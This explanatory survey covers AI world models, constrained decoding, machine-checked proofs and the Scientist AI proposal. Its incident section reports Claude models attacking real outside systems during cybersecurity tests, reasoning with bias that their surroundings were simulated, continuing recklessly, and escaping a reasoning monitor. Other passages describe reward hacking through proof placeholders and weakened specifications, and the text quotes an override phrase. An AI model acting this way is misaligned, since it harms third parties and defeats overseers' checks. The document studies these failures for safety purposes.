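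| Training before imitation and task rewards | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 84.6 | 59.4 | 70.6 |
| Predicting the next observation | 76.8 | 86.7 | 67.2 | 73.2 |
| Answering the agent's questions | 83.1 | 90.1 | 73.4 | 76.6 |

The smaller agent's advantage over next-observation training was largest on tasks that depend on several earlier steps, such as cooling an object or finding two of them. This supports the idea that useful predictions are selective. But some of the gain may also have come from the 30-billion-parameter model's knowledge, especially in ALFWorld, where the agents trained on next observations learned from the raw text without that model. Cai and colleagues also found that without the imitation stage, their method did about as well in ALFWorld as no preliminary training.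 Giving agents the answers to other agents' questions would be a useful control, similar to Che and colleagues' mismatched observations.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, studied the lasting effects of prediction training inside the networks. Three of them had also worked on Reinforcement World Model Learning, and they began by repeating its ALFWorld experiment. Agents trained on task rewards alone scored 84.6% on familiar kinds of tasks and 71.9% on less familiar ones. Training first on rewarded prediction raised these scores to 87.0% and 81.8%. Supervised prediction harmed performance more than in the original experiment, and the agent averaged 60.8% even after training on task rewards.

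They then compared how the two stages had changed the network's weights. In each layer, a change to the weights responds to certain patterns in the layer's input and adds certain patterns to its output. They identified the 500 output patterns that prediction training had changed most and removed them from the changes made by later task training. The agent did no worse, scoring 91.7% and 84.9%. When they kept only the part of the task training that responded to prediction training's 500 main input patterns, scores remained high, at 83.6% and 79.7%. So the two kinds of training seem to rely on similar features of a situation but use them differently.

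This suggests that an agent learns what to pay attention to from learning to predict, and what to do from practice with task rewards. Xu and colleagues also found that the two-stage agent visited more situations and tried more actions, which fits Che and colleagues' finding that training broadens an agent's search. However, nobody has made the same measurements on an agent trained with coin flips. If its weights changed in a similar way, the shared patterns would have little to do with knowledge of the world.

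### When an agent takes the real world for a simulation

Agents trained and tested in simulated environments need to detect when their actions have real consequences. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

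Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It revised that explanation in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) also covers a fourth incident and concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way, discounting considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found the models reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

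The researchers tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When it saw stronger signs that they were real, it mentioned possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

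Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Better prediction of the next observation would not have prevented this. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A command can return the same text in both cases, so a model that predicts the text perfectly may still fail to predict whether the command will hurt somebody.

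An agent can have reason to stop even when it isn't certain that its surroundings are real. Suppose it gains 10 points for completing an exercise and loses 1,000 for damaging a real system. It should continue only if the chance that the system is real is below 1%, so an agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should stop. Biased reasoning can push the agent's estimate of that chance below 1%, and a reckless agent gives too little weight to the damage. The experiments with Mythos 5 point to both problems, since changing the evidence affected what it said about harm much more than what it did.

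Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single cause. It found examples in records of reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the bias. One monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because after reading the model's reasoning it also concluded that nothing was real.

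In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about concluding how they would behave in a real one.

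## Programs, plans and proofs that a machine can check

Developers can also leave a language model's predictions as they are and accept only outputs that pass a mechanical check. The check can range from the format of a reply to every step of a proof. Some checks work only on finished outputs, while others steer the model as it writes or supply the reward that trains it.

### Blocking invalid tokens

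Software that calls a language model often needs the reply in a fixed format, such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. One missing bracket can make the whole reply unusable, and constrained decoding prevents such errors. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a reply that fits the format's grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the model finishes within its length limit, the reply always fits the grammar.

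However, blocking tokens can change what the model says. Suppose a hospital's model must label each patient's message "urgent" or "routine", and each word is one token. Without constraints, the model starts with "urgent" 90% of the time and "routine" 10% of the time. But after "urgent" it nearly always continues with "care is not needed", and it stops after the single word only 1% of the time. After "routine" it stops 90% of the time. The probabilities of the two valid replies are

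urgent: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

routine: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Among valid replies, "urgent" should therefore appear 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 9% of the time, but constrained decoding produces it 90% of the time. Both words are allowed as a first token, so the model picks "urgent" as often as before, and the grammar then forces it to stop.

To get the right proportions, a sampler would have to choose each token t with probability

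p(t | prefix, valid) ∝ p(t | prefix) × V(prefix + t)

where V is the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would end up with a valid reply. Constrained decoding in effect replaces every V above zero with 1, because a grammar shows only whether a valid ending exists and not how likely the model is to write it. V does the same job as the cost of the next state in ACAS X, but a language model has far too many possible continuations to calculate it by working backwards.

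Samplers can correct the distortion without knowing V exactly. The simplest lets the model write freely and discards invalid replies. This gives exactly the right proportions, and here it takes about ten attempts per valid reply (1 / 0.099). If only one reply in a million is valid, it takes about a million attempts, which is impractical.

Another way is to keep constrained decoding but weight each reply by how much probability the grammar allowed at each step. In the example, "urgent" gets a weight of 0.01 and "routine" 0.9. Out of 1,000 constrained replies, the 900 labelled "urgent" have a total weight of 9 and the 100 labelled "routine" have 90. Picking a reply at random in proportion to its weight gives "urgent" 9% of the time, which is the correct rate. With only ten replies, though, there is a 35% chance that none is "routine", and weighting cannot then correct the result. Sequential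 Monte Carlo methods apply the weights during generation. They build many partial replies at once, regularly dropping those with low weights and copying those with high ones.

The format can also interfere with reasoning if it makes the model choose a label before writing its explanation. Developers can let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer, which also makes a mismatch like the one in the example less likely. The grammar still accepts both labels for every patient, so it cannot catch a wrong one.

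### World models written as programs

A program can also be the world model. A language model writes rules for how an environment behaves as code, the developers test the code against recordings, and a planner runs it to compare actions. Meta's CWM uses a network to predict what code will do, but here an ordinary computer runs the code exactly, so the uncertainty is about whether the code describes the world correctly.

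*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents OneLife, a system that learns such rules from a single episode of a survival game. The game, Crafter-OO, is like a simpler Minecraft, with zombies, cows, trees and tools. A language model explores it without rewards or goals. The researchers tell the model what is common in such games, for example that hostile creatures exist, but not the rules of this one. The model must play well enough to survive, because a player choosing actions at random dies before seeing much.

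OneLife then compares the state of the game before and after each action. For every change, a language model writes a small Python program, called a law, that would explain it. A law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for one part of the next state. One law might cover how the player moves and another how a zombie moves. Laws resemble the STRIPS rules that Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted from transformers, except that a law's effects can be random.

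Many of the proposed laws are wrong, so OneLife gives each law i a weight θᵢ and combines their predictions:

p(o = v | s, a) ∝ Π φᵢ(o = v)^θᵢ

Here o is one feature of the next state, v is a possible value and φᵢ is the probability that law i assigns to it. The product covers only the laws that apply in state s with action a and predict o. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying, and a second law gives the reverse. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the combined chance of moving left is 67%. If the recordings support the first law, fitting pushes the second law's weight towards zero and the combined chance rises towards 80%.

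To test the result, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with 6 to 10 impossible ones, such as one where the player has crafted a tool without the materials. They measured how often each model rated the true state most likely. They also had each model generate a next state and counted the changes needed to turn it into the true one.

| Model | True state ranked first | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
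| Random predictions | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder, one program without randomness | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by an earlier method (PoE-World) | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, without fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

WorldCoder's score shows how badly a program without randomness can fit a random world. It predicts a single outcome, so if the zombie goes the other way, the program has given what happened a probability of zero. OneLife did best at ranking, and it beat the PoE-World weighting in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still ranked an impossible state first more than four times out of five. The low number of changes is less impressive than it looks, because most of the game's state stays the same from one step to the next. Even so, simulating whole strategies inside the model did distinguish better ones from worse ones.

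The way OneLife handles randomness also limits it. The model treats the features of the next state as independent, given the current state and the action. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of killing a zombie, and the player gets a reward only if the zombie dies. A model that predicts the two results separately will give a 25% chance to each of two impossible outcomes, a dead zombie with no reward and a living zombie with a reward. These outcomes would appear in half of a planner's simulations of the attack, unless somebody defined the two results as a single feature.

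Crafter-OO also has no hidden information. Khan and colleagues built it from an existing game so that everything needed to calculate the next state appears in one structured list, which the language model can read. In a card game, the same visible cards can lead to different results because the players hold different hands. A program for such a game needs rules for how the cards work and a way to estimate what the opponents hold, and those estimates can't be checked directly against the observations. Hospital records present the same difficulty because they show symptoms and test results but only part of the disease.

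Laws written as code have an advantage over a network's weights because a developer can read them and delete the wrong ones, such as a law that lets zombies walk through walls. This requires a list short enough to read and a developer who knows the game.

### Proof checkers as a source of rewards

A recording can show that a rule failed, but it takes a mathematical proof to show that the rule holds in every case. A computer can check such a proof. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the user writes a statement and then a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Lean also includes large tools that search for steps automatically, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a mistake in those tools does not let a false proof through.

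This makes a proof checker a good partner for an unreliable writer. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when writing proofs, because the checker will reject the result and force another attempt. The same check can supply the reward for reinforcement learning:

r = 1 if the kernel accepts a complete proof of the required statement, and 0 otherwise

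Lean allows an author to leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", or to add an axiom that assumes the statement to be proved. A grader that didn't check for both would reward a model for theorems it hadn't proved.

Rewards from a sound checker are valuable because searching through many attempts magnifies a grader's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, and a grader accepts 1% of the invalid ones. For every 1,000 attempts, the grader will accept about one valid proof and ten invalid ones, so about 91% of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. Training that rewards all eleven will mostly teach the model to write invalid proofs that the grader accepts. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they used a language model to grade agents' predictions. A sound kernel accepts no invalid proofs, however many attempts the model makes.

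Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement learning with Lean checking its proofs, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

When a proof fails, the reward doesn't show why. It is 0 whether the statement is false, the AI model is not good enough or somebody wrote the definitions awkwardly. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a formal model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about. For example, a program that processes a list from the front may be much easier to reason about than one that does the same work from the back. Breaking a theorem into smaller statements helps, because the AI model can then earn a reward for each one it proves.

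### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem twice

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that took mathematicians months to check. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer has checked. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. By comparison, the proof of the four-colour theorem formalised in 2005 had about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

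The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how statements depend on one another. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could see which pieces were ready to work on. A researcher occasionally gave instructions, such as which part to do next.

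Two months later, 1,000 agents organized in a different team structure proved the same theorem without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text generated | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
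| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | One lead agent, a shared database and ordinary software tools |

The November agents had a head start, so the table does not measure how much better the newer model was. They received a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the necessary definitions and 47 results that the September team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof, and the agents did not have to do it. They did organise the work themselves, and a grader checked what they submitted.

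Nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust the result. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders. The statement mentions nothing more advanced than whole numbers, addition and powers, so even if the agents had defined an advanced concept wrongly, the theorem would still be true as long as the kernel accepted the proof. The faulty definition would matter only to people reusing it elsewhere.

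The proof verifies existing mathematics without adding to it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, called the work an extraordinary achievement. But he also explains in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we can learn a great deal from it about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

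Other 2026 proofs combine new results with the same kind of check. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI also took 17 hours to check a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours and concludes that the cost fell by a factor of roughly 10,000. This compares hours of human labour with elapsed time, during which many copies of a model may have been working, so the saving in money may be smaller.

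The September proof came from a general-purpose language model, whose training begins with next-token prediction. The proof is trustworthy because the kernel checked it. In this field, next-token prediction and formal checking are parts of one system rather than alternatives.

### Proofs about software

A program is a mathematical object, so a computer can check proofs about what the program does. Until recently, writing these proofs took so much expert work that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

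The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs extend these tests to every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs show that the compiled programs exit normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

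The proofs came to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a language similar to Lean, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including one that could make the widely used library libexpat write past the end of a block of memory.

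Claude wrote these proofs about compiled code for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, rather than about the source code programmers write, so they do not depend on the compiler being free of bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) applies the same idea to x86, a more common family of chips whose instructions are harder to model. It presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one program. Zellic and V12 believe this is the first published proof of its kind.

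A proof about software rests on a model of the machine. According to OpenNET, Claude's proofs leave out programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, and hardware that malfunctions. Software that a proof doesn't cover can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that runs Lean programs.

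Not crashing is also a modest goal, since a compression library can run without crashing and still return the wrong file. Claude proved the stronger claim that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The proof doesn't show that the description matches CPython itself, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known exceptions.

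### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

This Lean program is supposed to sort a list of numbers. It comes with a proof that its output is always in order:

```
def sortList (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem output_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program discards the list and returns an empty one. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts it. The mistake is in the specification, which should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With both conditions, only a program that sorts correctly can pass.

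Unit tests, which compare a program's output with the right answer for a few chosen inputs, would catch the empty list. But they check only those inputs. If the reward depends on three tests, a program can store the three answers and return nonsense for every other list, and training will reinforce that trick if the model finds it. A proof rules out the trick because it covers every list. Using both is better than using either alone, since the tests can still reveal a specification that does not match what its author intended.

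Even experts often make mistakes when they write specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of problems that tests whether AI can write programs and prove them correct. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. Training on those problems could reward a model for proving the wrong thing, or deny it a reward for a correct answer.

Sometimes a request has no single right specification. If a program must return the second-largest number in the list 5, 5, 3, the answer could be 5 or 3, depending on whether repeats count. CLEVER scores a model's specification by whether it is logically equivalent to the reference specification. As Sosso and colleagues point out, this fails when the two express different but defensible readings of the same request. A checker can show that the two differ, but someone still has to ask the customer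 which one they meant.

The risk grows when one model writes the specification, the program and the proof. If it is rewarded only for proofs that pass, weakening the specification is the easiest way to succeed. In the November experiment, the experimenters prevented this by supplying the 60 statements themselves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a less controlled case, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to translate some of the company's software into Lean. This led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct, because the proofs cover only the model's own translation and the properties it chose. In their view, the hard part of verification has moved from writing proofs to writing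 specifications.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", because people use it for very different things. A buyer would need to know which property the developers proved, for which inputs and under which model of the machine.

Much of what people expect from software is not written down. An online shop that refunds the same order twice doesn't crash, so neither a fuzz test nor a proof that the program never crashes would reveal the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Language models may therefore help uncover unwritten rules, partly because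 they are trained on so much text about what people expect programs to do. For machines that act in the physical world, the rules also have to describe the surroundings, a task Britain's Safeguarded AI programme took on.

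## Scientist AI: training a predictor to explain text instead of imitating it

Scientist AI, a proposal led by Yoshua Bengio, is meant to give trustworthy probabilities to statements such as "this drug speeds recovery" or "this action will hurt somebody". No program can check such statements the way a proof checker can check whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as a language model, but its training would reward it for explaining why people wrote what they did rather than for predicting what they would write next.

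Bengio worries that current training produces goals nobody chose. Models first imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effects on whoever judges them. The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes these dangers and proposes Scientist AI as a safer path. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In his November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compared the predictor he wants to build to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without preferring any outcome.

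The fullest account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), describes the system's central component, the Predictor, and argues that training is very unlikely to give it hidden goals. Older proposals for AI "oracles" would have confined a finished superintelligence to a secure container and allowed it only to answer questions. Scientist AI is supposed to make containment less important by preventing hidden goals from forming.

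### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose the training text includes a press release in which a drug's maker writes "The drug speeds recovery". Next-token training would make a model more likely to write the same thing. Scientist AI first rewrites the sentence as a record of who said it:

*On 3 March 2025, the drug's maker stated in a press release: "The drug speeds recovery."*

This record is true whether or not the drug works. Bengio and his co-authors call the rewriting step contextualization. It marks direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and everything else as communication acts, with their source and date. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and which the Predictor must infer.

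The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement y is true, given a context x. Its target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the set of n records. TabPFN also aims at a posterior, but it learns from simulated tables instead of real text.

Invented numbers show what the target rewards. Say the prior chance that the drug works is 30%. The maker would issue the press release 90% of the time if the drug works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, because it wants to sell the drug either way. Then

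P(works | press release) = 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

If a thousand websites copy the press release without checking it, the probability stays at 39%, because they would have copied it whether or not the drug works. A next-token predictor trained on those copies would become more likely to repeat the claim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the same point in *The Scientist AI* about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. After contextualization, the system learns more about the people who make these claims from each new one, without necessarily becoming more likely to agree with them.

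Now a hospital with no financial stake in the drug also reports that it works. If the hospital would report this 80% of the time when the drug works and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the probability that the drug works rises to 84%.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the records. Whenever somebody claims something, it must include the truth of the claim among the candidates. This gives the Predictor practice at judging facts even in subjects where nearly all the records are communication acts. The Explainer might also suggest "The hospital chose by chance who got the drug". The Predictor judges every suggestion, so the Explainer does not have to be trustworthy. If the Predictor puts the chance of that statement at 80%, and the chance that the drug works at 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false, the average is

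0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%

The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. If its direct answer were 95%, the two answers would conflict, and training is supposed to penalise such inconsistencies. A user can also inspect the hidden statements, much like the steps of an argument.

A program called the Scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It queries the Predictor about a harmful event H that the designers have specified, once on the assumption that it releases the answer q and once on the assumption that it releases nothing. It withholds the answer if

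logit Q(H | do(release q)) − logit Q(H | do(release nothing)) ≥ α

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, logit p is log(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold. If the risk is the same either way, as it might be for the drug, the Scaffold releases the 84%. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that they would at 55%, and the chance that releasing this number would lead to harm at 30%. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, and a Scaffold with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

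When risks are small, log-odds respond to relative changes. With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold would block an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million (a difference of 0.69), but release one that raised a risk from 30% to 40% (0.44). The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. A doctor in an emergency may need the answer, and Bengio and colleagues write that such cases need a separate analysis.

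### Requirements without an algorithm

Much of this pipeline exists only as requirements. Bengio and colleagues say what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also require a training penalty that is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior, but give no formula for it that a developer could compute.

Sorting records into facts and claims is harder than the press release suggests. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, though it is a conclusion drawn from many studies and not a measurement. In the November talk, Bengio put claims in scientific papers among the communication acts. Filing a false claim as a fact is much worse than filing a true measurement as a claim, which loses some evidence. The false claim gets a posterior probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat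 records as claims by default and recommend checks on data quality. They leave deliberate attacks on the rewriting step to future work.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An accurate predictor can still be dangerous if its predictions change what happens. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup correctly and could do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

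Training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose, for example, that a bank's depositors withdraw their money if a published forecast puts the chance of the bank's failure above 50%, and otherwise leave it there. Two different forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated.

| Published forecast | What depositors do | Chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave their money | 5% | 0.20 |
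| 99% | Withdraw it | 99% | 0.06 |

The penalty is the one used in next-token prediction, averaged over the two possible outcomes, that the bank fails or survives. The 99% forecast gets a lower penalty because the outcome is more certain. If developers scored the predictor on events that happened after publication, training would favour the forecast that ruins the bank.

Bengio and colleagues prevent this with a condition they call consequence invariance. Training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of records. Developers may add later events to the records for a new training run, but they may not choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing their released forecasts with later events, so they give up an obvious way to choose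 a forecaster.

The Predictor still has to understand the effects of its answers. The Scaffold can query it about the bank's chance of failure if the published forecast were 5%, or 99%, and look for a forecast q that remains correct once published:

q = Q(failure | do(publish q))

Both 5% and 99% satisfy this. The Scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The preference for a solvent bank is therefore in readable code instead of hidden in the network. But the method needs correct answers about forecasts that nobody published, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring those answers are correct is an open problem.

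The mathematical definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where ν is the probability that a training step turns one Predictor into another. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published forecasts. A Predictor that has the left–right symmetry itself cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. However, it can steer the counter to 0, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has. The paper also acknowledges that it is difficult to verify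 the condition by observing how a system behaves.

### The safety theorem

With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior exactly. Real training stops earlier and produces one of many possible imperfect Predictors. The safety theorem concerns the chance that the resulting Predictor is dangerous.

The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight or helping one actor accumulate too much power. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail (the Scaffold's check for harm) would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand a system optimising against the definition would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem. They argue that a rougher definition is enough here because training never optimises the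 Predictor for H.

The theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar training penalties. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within any band. Then, at every training step t,

P(dangerous at step t) ≤ C × R

In the proof, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training is in that band times the share of dangerous Predictors there. No share exceeds C × R, and the chances of being in each band add up to 1, so the total can't exceed C × R either. If one random Predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the bound is one in a thousand. The bound rises to 1, and so guarantees nothing, if training makes them a million times more common.

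The safety case therefore depends on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. It is not enough for dangerous Predictors to be rare before training, because random networks that play Go well are also extraordinarily rare, yet training finds them easily because it rewards winning. Consequence invariance is meant to keep C small by removing any reward that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them if something it does reward, such as a coherent set of answers, happens to be more common among them.

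The theorem also measures danger by the posterior instead of by what would really happen. If the records contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, the posterior will underestimate the risk of recommending it, and a Predictor that makes the same error will count as safe. LeCun's guardrails have the same weakness.

A further condition is that the guardrail would be adequate with a perfect Predictor, which checking each answer separately does not guarantee. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the Scaffold releases 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.09. If the increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, and a risk of one in a million becomes 0.8%. The paper suggests giving the Scaffold a total risk budget but leaves the details to future work.

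### Twenty errors or one

Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous Predictors to be rare because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must fail on 100 replies to each of 100 users before severe harm occurs. If the failures are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In the November talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for Go. If about one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

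Independence does nearly all the work in these calculations. Suppose a disaster requires the Predictor to underestimate 20 risks, each with a chance of 1 in 10. If the errors are independent, the probability is 10⁻²⁰. Now add a single flaw, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, that causes all 20 errors at once:

0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.001

The disaster is now about 10¹⁷ times more likely, and almost all of its probability comes from the shared flaw. We should expect shared flaws because one network produces every answer. For example, Rahmani tested Meta's Code World Model and traced many of its wrong answers to the way it splits text into tokens.

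The paper calls the chatbot figure illustrative and defines R as the true share of dangerous Predictors, including those with a shared flaw. The theorem therefore still holds when errors are correlated, but there is less reason to expect R to be small.

An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a more general bound on the share of dangerous Predictors in a band:

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

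K measures how well the features that guide training, such as the size of its adjustments, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. K₀ measures how far the random starting settings favour them, and N is the number of patterns of error that could cause the harm. dΨ measures how rare each pattern is. With 20 independent errors, dΨ would be 20 × log 10 ≈ 46, but the shared flaw reduces it to log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Bengio and colleagues assume that dΨ is large, but acknowledge that it can shrink sharply if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely without changing its training penalty.

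Their main reply is that a shared flaw would usually show up in training. A Predictor that underestimated 20 related risks would also contradict itself on reworded questions, or on questions where one answer implies another, and this would raise its penalty. They also require a minimum share of training to cover questions about harm. This helps with flaws that affect many trained questions, but less with a flaw that appears only in situations missing from training. It also does not reduce R in the main theorem, because the theorem uses the worst band even if training almost never ends there. The appendix corrects for this by weighting each band by the chance that training ends in it.

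The paper proposes testing the argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would not prove it, because random sampling could not detect a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance, and even that might be too common for a system that could escape human control.

### What the safety case excludes

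The theorem covers only hidden goals, or anything that behaves like them, in a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse of honest answers, honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, larger agents built on the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact. They also exclude prompts designed to deceive the system, though contextualization may offer some protection. With contextualization, a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system as a record that somebody wrote those words.

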